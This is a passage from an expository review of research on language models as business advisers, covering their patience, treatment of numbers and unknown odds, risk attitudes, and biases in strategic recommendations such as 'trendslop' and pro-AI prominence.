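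Reasoning made Qwen3-4B less patient, the opposite of what Goli and Singh found with GPT-4. It chose $31 now over $620 in a week, on the grounds that money today could meet immediate needs. In another run, the researchers told it to answer as a heroin-dependent patient. It chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the later payment when that rose to $925. Its written reasons were nearly the same both times, and both supported taking the $47. A client who read only the explanation would have been misled about the second choice.

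### Larger sums and newer models

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, a choice closer to an investment decision. One option paid $20,000 in six months, and the other paid $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Each model answered 960 versions of the question, which varied in wording, deadline and the order of the options. The table shows how often five of the models chose the later payoff when the prompt set no deadline.

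| Model | Sooner option listed first | Later option listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 92% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% |

Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and the Qwen model favoured the later payoff whichever order the options were listed in. Sonnet and Haiku mostly picked the option listed second, so an average of their answers would suggest a moderate preference that neither model has.

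Waiting for $100,000 instead of taking $20,000 earns about 18.5% a year, and waiting for $300,000 earns about 33%. GPT-5.4 chose the later payoff 62.5% of the time at $100,000 and every time at the two higher amounts. Claude Opus 4.7's share of later choices rose from 81% to 100%. At a discount rate of 8%, even the $100,000 is worth more than twice as much today as the $20,000, so a company with that rate should always wait. Both models fell somewhat short of always waiting at $100,000, but their discount rates were far below the rates of over 100% that GPT-4 showed in 2023. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough because the new task uses larger sums and longer delays, both of which tend to lower discount rates in people.

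In another test, the money had to arrive by a deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years, only the six-month option could meet it. Claude Opus 4.7 always chose that option, and GPT-5.4 did so at least 97% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payoff about half the time, and its choice depended almost entirely on the order of the options. The researchers think the Claude models follow a simple cut-off at ten years and do not reason about delivery. A model that reasoned correctly would also switch at ten years, so the choices up to that point fit either explanation. Haiku and Sonnet became sensitive to order again at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, which is better evidence for a cut-off.

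Other recent studies also found unstable choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly relationship between delay length, premium size and willingness to wait in most models, including several reasoning models. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models to decide whether a user should accept a one-hour delay to an appointment in return for $1 to $25. This test prices an hour of waiting and does not measure how a later payoff loses value, but the model does choose for someone else, as an adviser does. For users in Europe, the price averaged about $6 with GLM-5.2 and $21 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Mistral Large 3's averages were between $9 and $18 across continents under two wordings of the prompt, but its price was $25 for all 193 countries under a third wording with the same meaning. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were much steadier,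 and their prices closely followed average incomes.

Neither of the studies that name recent models covers the strongest ones available at the end of 2026.

### Inside one small model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for where in a model the choice between sooner and later payoffs is made. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is small enough to study closely and answers without a separate reasoning stage. Text passes through its 36 layers in turn. Each layer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a second component, which transforms the result.

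The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that led to different choices, copied one component's internal activity from the first run into the second, and checked whether the choice changed. Four methods, including patching, pointed to layers 17 to 35, and the attention component in layer 24 stood out in every method that examined components. A simple classifier using the activity in layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term content 99% of the time.

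Within this region, the model's activity was ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. At the few tokens that end the user's message and open the reply, this graded scale became a binary signal for "short" or "long". That may help explain why the model can represent many time spans and still make crude choices about them.

The researchers could also shift the model's choice. Adding a "long-term" direction to the activity in layer 22 raised the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4, and adding the opposite direction lowered them. In open-ended answers, the same intervention moved the text from urgent problems towards strategy, but a stronger intervention made the writing worse.

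It is too early to rely on this method to adjust the patience of a commercial adviser. The researchers call the steering evidence suggestive, and it comes from a single small model. The same layers also carry information about whether a chain of reasoning is reliable, so they are not specific to time. When the team repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models, any single attention layer contributed much less in the larger models. Changing a model's patience might also change its attitude to risk, since Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, argue that models represent the two preferences in a linked way. Another possible method is further training, which Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used to set a model's attitude to risk close to a chosen target, though they did not try this with patience.

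### From hypothetical money to a company's money

Even a small error in patience could matter for strategy. In the earlier example, the speculative option B needed a 9.3% chance of success to beat option A. An adviser that applied the questionnaire's k of 0.0016 per day would require about 18%. But there are several reasons to doubt that a model uses the same k when answering the questionnaire and when advising on strategy.

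A person who takes $100 today over $150 later may have rent to pay, or may not trust that the $150 will come. A model has no such reasons, and when asked which it prefers, its answer may largely reflect how people write about such choices. A company's discount rate depends on what its capital costs and what else it could do with the money. A model that has this rate can use it to compare sooner and later payoffs for the company, whatever it would choose for itself.

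The model's role may matter as well. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 behaved differently when advising a teenager or a pensioner than when role-playing one. Their test used gambles, so it shows that a model's own choices can be a poor guide to its advice, but not how its patience would change with its role.

The biggest difference from business decisions is that most of these experiments treat the later payoff as certain, while a distant payoff in business is usually doubtful. Models may not separate delay from risk. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to explain its choices, it wrote more about risk and uncertainty as the delay grew, although the question mentioned no risk. A model that always waits for the larger sum when both sums are certain could therefore still recommend cost-cutting over research because the research might not pay off. A model could also choose the smaller, sooner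 sum for itself but advise a business to favour the long term, because business writing often praises long-term thinking. In one large test of business advice, models did favour the long term.

AI advice could also make the client less patient, whatever it recommends. *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026) reports on experiments in which advice from a computerised agent made future delays feel longer, and people then made more impatient financial choices. If executives react the same way, measuring the model's patience would miss part of the advice's effect.

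A more direct test would include the company's 8% discount rate and make both payoffs certain, using the earlier choice between $200M in six years and $136M in one, which are equal in value at that rate. If an adviser consistently chose the $136M, whichever option came first and across several wordings, neither risk nor the discount rate could explain its preference for the nearer payoff.

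## How language models treat missing numbers and unknown odds

The experiments on patience gave models an amount and a date for every payoff. Real proposals often lack one or both, and a speculative option usually also lacks a reliable probability. A model could treat such an option unfairly by giving too little weight to a strength that the proposal describes only in words, or by marking the option down because nobody knows the odds. Researchers have a fair amount of evidence on how numbers affect models, though most of it is indirect. They have studied people's reactions to unknown odds for decades but have run few such tests on models.

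### Swapping numbers for words

Nobody appears to have published a format swap test of language models, so it is unknown whether they show the quantification fixation that Chang and colleagues found in people. Two studies come close to such a test.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, replaced numerical odds with words in choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The swap is fair only if the model treats the words as equivalent to the numbers they replace, so the researchers first measured what probability each model assigned to 14 phrases. They had each model choose between a stated chance of a prize and a chance described in words, such as "unlikely", and varied the stated chance until the model picked each option half the time. If that happened at 30%, the model was treating "unlikely" as 30%. The researchers then put the phrases into the safer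 lottery, the riskier one, or both.

The seven models included GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving the odds in words made the models' choices less consistent and changed the risk attitudes the researchers inferred from those choices. The wording of odds therefore seems to matter even when a model's own reading of the words stays roughly constant. However, we can't tell from a change in inferred risk attitude whether the models moved towards the option with the numbers. The words also matched the numbers only approximately, because the researchers had to use the closest available pair of phrases and rescale their probabilities to add up to 100%.

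Measuring the probability phrases first was a sensible precaution. According to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models put these phrases in much the same order as people do but attach distorted probabilities to them. A manager who writes that success is "unlikely" may therefore mean a different probability from the one the model uses, which could change the recommendation even if the model had no bias towards numbers.

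In the other study, *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) generated a risk score that drifted up or down over 16 readings and asked models whether the next reading would be above or below 0.5. The prompt contained the readings from one series and a written summary, without figures, of a different series. The two sources pointed to opposite answers, and only one was right. When the models were given only the correct source, they nearly always answered correctly.

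All four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, and the larger ones sometimes did worse than chance when the summary was right. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B relied more on the text, perhaps partly because they were slightly worse at reading the numbers. Gemma 2 9B was the most balanced. Nearly all the models gave more weight to whichever source came last, and this effect was stronger for the text than for the numbers.

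These are small open models, and their disagreement suggests that a preference for numbers depends on how developers train a model. The two sources contradicted each other, so the experiment is not a format swap test. A reader might also have good reason to trust 16 readings over somebody's summary of them.

### Numbers that should carry no weight

People tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested it on seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Each model answered on a numbered scale after reading each of two versions of a management scenario. Both versions contained the same relevant facts, but one also included an irrelevant number. All seven models' answers shifted towards that number, by an average of 16% of the scale's length,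 or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale.

More reasoning did not weaken the anchor's effect, but the models' reasoning ranged from only about 100 tokens per answer for GPT-5.1 to about 1,600 for DeepSeek-R1, so the result may not hold for much longer reasoning. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced the shift in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by about 1.5% of the scale, which could be chance.

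Anchoring can favour the legible option or count against it. A memo that mentions last year's $2M saving could lower a model's estimate of what a research project might earn, and a mention of a $50B market could raise it.

Irrelevant numbers also affect what models recall. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, asked four open models for facts such as the area of Sapporo, after showing them the areas of several other places. The answers shifted towards the average of the examples. This effect grew with more examples and was stronger in the smaller models. The examples also changed the larger models' internal representation of the quantity, but that change had less effect on their answers. The task involved only recall, with no choice between options.

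Models can also fail to use figures they can recall. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models which of two rivers was longer, which of two cities had more people, and similar questions. They also asked separately for each length or population. The models would have done better if they had answered by comparing their own figures. The order of the two names was the strongest shortcut. Fame had a smaller effect, with models roughly 10% to 25% more likely to be right when the larger item was also the better known. For the smallest models, order, fame and word associations predicted the choice better than the model's own figures did. Step-by-step reasoning made models of every size use the figures more.

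If fame has a similar effect on advice, a model could favour a widely discussed strategy over an obscure one even in a memo that contains no figures. That would be closer to a preference for well-evidenced options than for numbers. However, rivers and cities differ greatly from corporate strategy, and a strategy may be famous because it works.

### Statistics, ratings and sales talk

Early studies disagreed about whether statistics make a text more persuasive to a model. Aggarwal and colleagues found that adding statistics to a website made it more prominent in the answers of AI search engines. In 2024, Wan and colleagues gave models web pages with conflicting answers to a question. The models relied mostly on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features such as scientific references. Both findings may be right, because a page can take up more of an answer without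 changing the answer's conclusion.

Ye, Wang and colleagues later tested models that judge other models' answers, in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They had GPT-4 add an invented book reference to one of two answers and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. In another test, they told the judge that 90% of people believed one answer was better. Across these and ten other kinds of bias, the more advanced models did well overall but still had significant biases in some tasks.

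*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the number of paragraphs and the variety of vocabulary helped to predict which arguments persuaded models, but not which persuaded people. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which tested hotel choices, suggests that models may give more weight to attributes described at greater length. A format swap test would therefore have to keep the verbal and numerical descriptions equally long, since verbal ones are usually longer.

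Models relied heavily on customer ratings in shopping experiments. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) describes more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by 30 to 80 percentage points, a much larger effect than in people. The researchers point out that ratings are often a poor guide to measured quality. But the experiment changed the rating itself, not its format, and a shopper with little other information might reasonably follow it.

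*Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that praise could outweigh a numerical limit when two small models chose between software tools for a task. Some tools had a limit, such as a maximum file size, that was too low for the job. Adding praise to such a tool's listing raised how often one model picked it from 16% to 51%. The errors were concentrated in cases that required more than reading a single number, such as comparing a limit in megabytes with one in gigabytes. When the researchers moved the limits from prose into labelled fields, the same model's correct picks rose from 49% to 88%, mainly because the praise had less effect. The other model improved only when they removed the sales text.

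Because the labelled fields changed only how the numbers were presented, this is one of the better pieces of evidence that format affects a model's choice. The result also resembles the finding that people use awkward fractions less than easy scores. A number may have to be easy to compare before it can outweigh well-written prose. If so, a table of savings would influence a model more than the same savings scattered through ten pages.

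### Figures that a model makes up

When a proposal lacks a number, a user may ask the model to supply one. If the model doesn't have the answer, it can either acknowledge that or guess. Nobody can look up a research project's chance of success, so an estimate of it is close to a guess.

One invented figure can settle a decision. In the earlier example, the speculative option B beat option A, worth $1.7M, once its chance of success exceeded 9.3%. B is worth $5.1M and wins if the model estimates the chance at 12%, but is worth $0.1M and loses if the estimate is 8%. A reader cannot tell from the memo which estimate is better founded. Invented figures can make any option look legible, including a speculative one. As a precaution, a user can ask for the estimate several times in separate conversations. If the answers range from 5% to 20%, the figure is little more informative than the words it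 replaced. Close agreement would not prove the estimate right, since a model can repeat the same error.

Writing the proposal with a model may also add figures. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written by models contained more statistical and logical arguments than essays written by people, who drew more on personal experience. The model-influenced essays also cited expert opinion, which was rare in the human ones. A manager who drafts a pitch with a model could end up with a more legible case for the same project.

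A forecast in the prompt can outweigh better evidence. In another experiment, Carletti and colleagues gave models a set of observations and a forecast from a tool that had supposedly analysed them. The forecast was always wrong, even though the observations pointed to the right answer. When the observations came first, several Qwen3 and Gemma models followed the forecast almost every time. Llama and Mistral models followed it less often. If a company used one model to estimate returns and another to compare projects, the second could likewise follow a wrong estimate over better evidence.

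Warning a model that a source is unreliable might not prevent this. Carletti and colleagues made some sources look unreliable by deleting half of the readings or by stating that the records behind a summary were incomplete or corrupted. Models followed these cues less consistently than they followed dates showing which source was newer.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Even a careful forecaster may be unable to put a probability on a new kind of project. Since Frank Knight's work in 1921, economists have distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard test of how people treat the difference.

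*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a common version of the Ellsberg problem. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You name a colour, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on with either urn, but many would rather draw from the known urn whichever colour they bet on.

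No single probability can explain this. Let q be the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn. Someone who strictly prefers the known urn for a bet on red must think q is less than ½. If the same person also prefers the known urn for a bet on black, they must think 1 − q is less than ½, so q would have to be more than ½ as well, which is impossible. The two preferences together therefore show ambiguity aversion, not just pessimism about red.

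One argument against preferring known odds is that you can remove the unknown urn's disadvantage by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name. Your chance of winning is then exactly 50%, whatever the urn contains. An argument for the preference is that people outside the laboratory often have good reason to distrust unknown odds, since whoever offers the bet may know more than they do.

Some decision theorists go further and defend caution towards unknown odds as rational. One cautious rule, maxmin expected utility, values each option at the least favourable probability that the evidence allows. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, considers it a plausible alternative standard for good decisions. The rule counts heavily against speculative options. In the earlier case where the evidence put option B's chance of success between 3% and 20%,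 it uses the 3%, values B at −$6.2M and picks A. It would pick B only if the lowest plausible chance exceeded 9.3%, however high the top of the range was.

Ambiguity aversion could also explain part of any preference for numbers. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) proposes that people avoid odds given in words because the words are ambiguous. Chang and colleagues ruled this out as the cause of quantification fixation by giving people a key to the phrases. A test of models would need the same kind of key.

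### Urn tests on models

*Sparks of Rationality* reports the clearest result. It gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and the same bet with unknown odds. The model chose the known odds almost every time, a preference called ambiguity aversion.

When the prompt stated all the odds, however, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely if it reasoned before answering. It took gambles worth more on average than the sure sum on offer and refused those worth less. It also treated probabilities almost exactly as stated. Its caution in the urn test is therefore hard to explain by a general dislike of gambling.

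Choosing the known odds almost every time may reflect only a very slight preference for them, because the known and unknown bets had the same prize. To measure the strength of the preference, a researcher would have to raise the prize on the unknown bet until the model switched. If the model gave up a 50% chance of $100 only when the unknown bet paid $125, it would be treating the unknown odds as 40%. If it switched at $101, its preference would be too small to matter much in business.

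The unknown bet also paid out only on red. A single low probability of drawing red from the unknown urn could therefore explain why a model always chose the known one. Offering the bet on black as well would have tested this explanation.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) analyses people's investment choices in two versions of an experiment. In one, participants knew the probability of one outcome but only the combined probability of the other two. In the control version, they knew all three probabilities. Everything else was the same, so the difference between the two sets of choices isolates the effect of not knowing the odds. The design would be easy to adapt for language models.

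Evidence on larger models is thin. Bini and colleagues asked twelve older models six questions about preferences, including Ellsberg's problem. Across the six, larger and more advanced models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 2 to one. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback may be part of the reason. We can't tell from these totals how the models answered Ellsberg's problem. Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Ellsberg-style urns, but assumed in the analysis that the chooser has a single probability for each event. The analysis can therefore measure how closely choices follow expected utility but can't detect ambiguity aversion.

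### Attitudes to risk in stronger models

Studies of leading models have mostly measured attitudes to risk in general. An adviser might reject a research project because it estimates that the odds are poor, or because it requires better odds than the client would. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) separated these two reasons by asking models to rate the danger in a situation before choosing what to do. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on steering a drone through wind, deciding how urgently a patient needed care, and allocating investments.

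Five of the models kept almost the same order from most cautious to boldest across all three tasks, but Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The models' attitudes also covered a narrower range than those of 100 people who did the same tasks. A company that consulted several models might therefore find less disagreement about risk than it would among a group of people, even if the advice were no better.

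Models differ more when they play poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six leading models play Texas Hold'em, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. Against copies, GPT-5.4 played about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro played only about 18% to 23%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between. When the models played each other, GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands and Gemini won 8%, though a model can win more hands without winning more money. When the researchers raised the cost of playing, most models became more cautious, but Gemini hardly changed.

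Leading models do not share a general tendency towards caution. In Kraishan's scenarios, all seven models leaned the opposite way from human loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Kraishan suggests that training may have taught the models to follow expected value, but results varied widely across the five scenarios.

A model's choices may depend more on whether it does the arithmetic than on any fixed attitude to risk. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step without calculating expected values. They fitted a formula in which a gain of x has the subjective value x^σ. At σ = 1, doubling a prize doubles its subjective value. Gemini's σ was about 0.5, so a prize has to be four times as large to have twice the subjective value.

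An adviser with that attitude would badly undervalue a large upside. If we ignore delay and take the probabilities as stated, it would value option B's 200M at only about 3.8 times option A's 14M, instead of 14.3 times. It would prefer B to A, which has a 90% chance of success, only if B's chance were above about 24%, compared with 6.3% at σ = 1. In *Sparks of Rationality*, where Qwen3-4B was free to calculate, its σ was close to 1. The two studies used different models and lotteries, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is a reason to worry about long memos in which the model never works out an expected value.

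The mood set by a prompt can also change a model's choices. In *Sparks of Rationality*, telling Qwen3-4B to answer with fear made it refuse almost every gamble, including clearly favourable ones. That instruction was explicit, so an ordinary memo with an anxious tone might have a much weaker effect or none.

### From an urn to a strategic bet

An urn is a poor model of a strategic bet. Its contents are fixed, while a company can run a pilot to learn more about a project before committing. Nothing about an urn suggests that either colour is more likely, but a board usually has at least some relevant experience. The urn's prize is also the same on both sides, whereas a speculative project usually appeals because its payoff is much larger.

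The biggest difference may be the size of the probability. Ellsberg's bet has odds of about 50%, and a speculative project's odds may be closer to 10%. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth proposed a formula in 1985 for how people adjust an uncertain probability p:

S(p) = p + θ(1 − p − p^β)

Here θ measures how far people adjust for ambiguity, and β determines whether they give more weight to higher or lower possible values of p. To explain Ellsberg's result, Einhorn and Hogarth took θ above 0 and β below 1. With illustrative values of θ = 0.2 and β = 0.5, people treat an uncertain 50% chance of winning as about 46%, so they prefer the urn with known odds. But they treat an uncertain 10% chance as about 22%, so they prefer it to a known 10% chance.

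If models behaved the same way, they could avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn and still favour a speculative project with unknown odds. The urn result from one small model therefore cannot establish even the direction of a bias in strategic advice. A better test would use a leading model, odds near 10%, and a prize many times larger than the safe one.

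## Which strategies language models recommend

Tasks with urns and lotteries isolate one feature of a choice at a time, but a manager is more likely to ask a model whether to cut costs or build something new. Several recent experiments test this kind of advice. In a large study, models preferred long-term strategies, the opposite of what a bias toward near-term payoffs would produce.

### Seven business dilemmas

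In the Harvard Business Review article *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave seven leading models seven either-or choices that companies face. Each model answered each question 50 times. The choices included long-term or short-term results, exploration or exploitation, and differentiation (offering something distinctive) or commoditization (selling a standard product mainly on price). The models also chose between augmentation, where technology helps employees do their jobs, and automation, where it replaces them.

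The models mostly gave the same answers, favouring the long term, differentiation and augmentation. An adviser that responded to the details of each situation should have given varied answers. The models split over exploration and exploitation, with ChatGPT leaning towards exploration.

Fifty runs are enough to distinguish a strong preference from chance, because a model with no preference would nearly always choose each option between 36% and 64% of the time. But they only show how a model responds to one wording, so the researchers also varied the text. They ran over 15,000 trials with different prompts, including some that asked for pros and cons, and over 15,000 with different descriptions of the company. Neither change had much effect on the models' preferences.

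Reversing the order of the two options reduced how often models chose the favoured answer by 19%. After a drop of that size, a model that had picked the long term in 95% of runs would still pick it in about three-quarters of them, but one that had picked it in 55% would now do so in less than half. The order of the options could therefore decide the outcome when a model's preference is weak.

These results count against the claim that models favour near-term payoffs, at least when the choice is described in general terms. They also fit poorly with a bias toward payoffs that are easy to quantify. The models recommended augmentation, even though a company can estimate the wages that automation would save more easily than what its staff might achieve with better tools.

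However, none of the options came with a payoff, a date or a probability, so the experiment could not show how models weigh these factors. "Long-term" is also a flattering word, and few managers call their own plans short-term. A model could endorse the long term in principle and still choose cost-cutting once a memo gave figures for it. Mueller and colleagues found that people can be similarly inconsistent about creativity.

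Uniform advice can be right more often than varied advice. Suppose differentiation is right for 70% of companies, and an adviser cannot tell which ones. Always recommending it would be right 70% of the time, while recommending it to a random 70% of companies and the alternative to the rest would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Uniform advice is a fault only if the adviser ignores information in the description that should change the recommendation.

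### When the context changes or is unclear

Context had much more effect in *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025), which asked models about sustainability and found that describing the organisation's culture substantially changed their answers. One possible reason for the difference is that describing a company's culture comes close to telling the model which values to apply, whereas the model has to infer the implications of a company's industry or size.

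Responding to context does not always improve a model's recommendations. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) suggests that the abilities that help leading models analyse a business accurately may also make them susceptible to framing that simpler models are too crude to detect. For example, a model could change its recommendation because a memo sounds gloomy, even though the evidence is the same.

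Real cases also tend to be missing facts. For *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three ambiguities, such as a vague goal or two conflicting instructions. Management experts then answered clarifying questions, and the researchers used the answers to write two more versions of each scenario, one with a single ambiguity left and one with none. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a decision for each of the 90 versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the recommendations from 1 to 5.

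Removing the ambiguities raised the average grade for respecting the scenario's constraints from 3.15 to 4.53. Grades for the quality of the decision and its justification also rose, but grades for actionability, or how easily a manager could carry out the advice, did not change significantly. A manager therefore could not tell from how practical the advice looked that the model had filled gaps with guesses.

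That last result rests on actionability, the least reliable of the four grades. When 16 practising managers graded a sample of ten answers, their average ranking agreed closely with Claude's on justification and constraints, but not reliably on actionability. Nearly every answer scored high on actionability, so the scores could show little difference between answers.

In one scenario, users were becoming emotionally attached to a company's AI companion. The company could expand aggressively, add safeguards and grow more slowly, or require medical oversight. Gemini recommended safeguards both before and after the clarification. Its answer before the clarification included a guess about how an upcoming AI safety summit would turn out and an argument that safeguards would create long-term value. The recommendation is sensible, but the answer was worded confidently and didn't indicate how much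 of it was assumption.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested how models respond to a flawed instruction. They told four models that the AI companion had to achieve "broad market adoption", defined as 100 users in the first month. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 planned around that target, and only Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected. The team used one scenario for each kind of flaw, which is too few to rank the models. The result does show that models can accept an absurd target that is precise and easy to check.

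### Recommending both options

When Romasanta and colleagues let the models answer freely, the models often recommended both options. ChatGPT sometimes did so even when asked to choose one, according to Rogelberg's (2026) Fortune article on the study, *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*. The sustainability study similarly found that models emphasised harmony between a company's social and financial goals.

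Pursuing both options can be the right choice. March argued that an organisation needs some exploration and some exploitation, and a large company can fund several projects at once. But Romasanta and colleagues warn against hybrid strategies that lack focus, and a limited budget can make a hybrid expensive. In the earlier example, option B is worth $5.1M at a 12% chance of success, and option A is worth $1.7M. If each project could run at half size for half the payoff, splitting the money would be worth $3.4M, less than B alone. If neither project works at half size, the company loses the full $10M.

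Advice to do both also hides how much the model favours each option. It could mean an even split of the budget, or 90% for cost-cutting and 10% for research. An experimenter could measure the preference by asking the model to divide a fixed budget. A client who doesn't ask has to decide the split alone, and many companies will already lean towards the legible option because exploitation gives quicker feedback.

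### What a fashionable label is worth

Romasanta and colleagues think models pick up the positive or negative associations of words such as "augmentation" and "commoditization". Their experiment could not separate the effect of the word from the effect of the strategy it names, but an experiment on salaries came close to doing so.

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) had eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, estimate salaries for AI jobs and closely matched non-AI jobs from US government records. In 495 pairs, they also swapped the two job titles and left the occupation, location, industry and other details unchanged. Giving a job the AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average. Recorded wages were only 2.7% higher for the AI jobs than for their matches, so the title raised estimates about 7% beyond what the records justified.

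If a fashionable label raised a model's estimate of option B's payoff by the same 10%, from $200M to $220M, B would need an 8.4% chance of success to beat A, instead of 9.3%. That would change the recommendation only if the model's estimate of B's chance of success was between those two figures. A label could have a larger effect if it also raised that estimate.

An experimenter could do a similar swap with strategies by calling option A an "efficiency programme" and option B a "transformation programme", then exchanging the names and keeping the payoffs, dates and probabilities the same. A model that compared the payoffs would choose the same option both times.

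Trabelsi and colleagues also asked the models for the five best investments, fields of study, careers or start-up ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and was usually first when it did. It was in nearly every list of start-ups and fields of study, but in only 41% of the investment lists. Since nobody knows how often AI should appear, the researchers call this prominence rather than bias. Their prompts asked what was best "right now" or "currently", and they cite other work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. They also turned off or minimised the models' reasoning, which an ordinary user might not do.

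In a third test, the models estimated how many degrees and other credentials university programmes had awarded. They overestimated the numbers for AI programmes by 28% more than those for similar programmes in other areas of computing. General enthusiasm for technology is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

AI start-ups are usually speculative, with payoffs that may be years away, but they are also very familiar because people write about them constantly. The pro-AI results suggest that models may favour options that are popular in their training text, whether or not anyone can check the payoff. This would put obscure speculative projects at a disadvantage to fashionable ones.

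### Recommending exploration and actually exploring

A model that recommends exploration in the abstract may not explore much itself. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) reports that most models explored less than people in an open-ended task and decided too early in favour of short-term value. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception and did better than people, so newer reasoning models may not share the problem.

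*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options and learns their payoffs only by trying them. The models explored too little when uncertainty made new information most valuable. They also developed fixed preferences from small accidental differences between the options. Similarly, in a long advisory conversation, a model could keep recommending an option it first picked because of its position in a list, though the experiment did not test conversations.

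These tasks are closer to managing a research budget than to choosing between two words. A model could advise a company to explore, but abandon a promising line of research after one poor result if it managed the budget itself.

### A preference for well-known companies

Investment advice offers another test of whether models favour familiar options. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to recommend stocks, funds, cryptocurrencies, savings products and mixed portfolios. Their 16,200 prompts varied details such as the client's budget, time horizon and risk tolerance. The models repeatedly recommended a few products, notably shares in Apple and Microsoft, and prompts designed to reduce the bias did not remove it.

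The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if a model recommends every product equally often and approaches 1 if a few products account for nearly all the recommendations. The average was 0.92, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean less varied advice, because the index counts only products that a model mentions at least once. A model that recommended only ten stocks, 1,000 times each, would score 0. If it also mentioned 990 other stocks once each, it would score 0.90, even though its advice would be slightly more varied.

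It is also unclear how much concentration in well-known companies is too much. Apple and Microsoft make up a large part of the stock market, so an investor who bought the whole market would hold a lot of both. To show that a model is biased towards familiar companies, an experimenter would have to give it equally good evidence about a famous company and an obscure one.

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which models tended to favour large companies when the evidence conflicted, and another in which a company's size raised the models' confidence. Kong and colleagues suggest that training text gives more coverage to large companies that have survived. If so, the models may be favouring well-documented options, which resembles the effect of fame on their answers about rivers and cities. This could also explain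 why models recommend both AI start-ups and Apple shares, which have little in common as investments but are both widely written about.

### Where the preferences might come from

Romasanta and colleagues attribute the models' strategic preferences to training text. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article in Strategy Science, makes the fullest case for this explanation. Common ideas gain an advantage over rare ones during both training and text generation. A model learns frequent patterns more thoroughly and gives common continuations a higher probability. The software that selects the next token then usually discards the least likely candidates.

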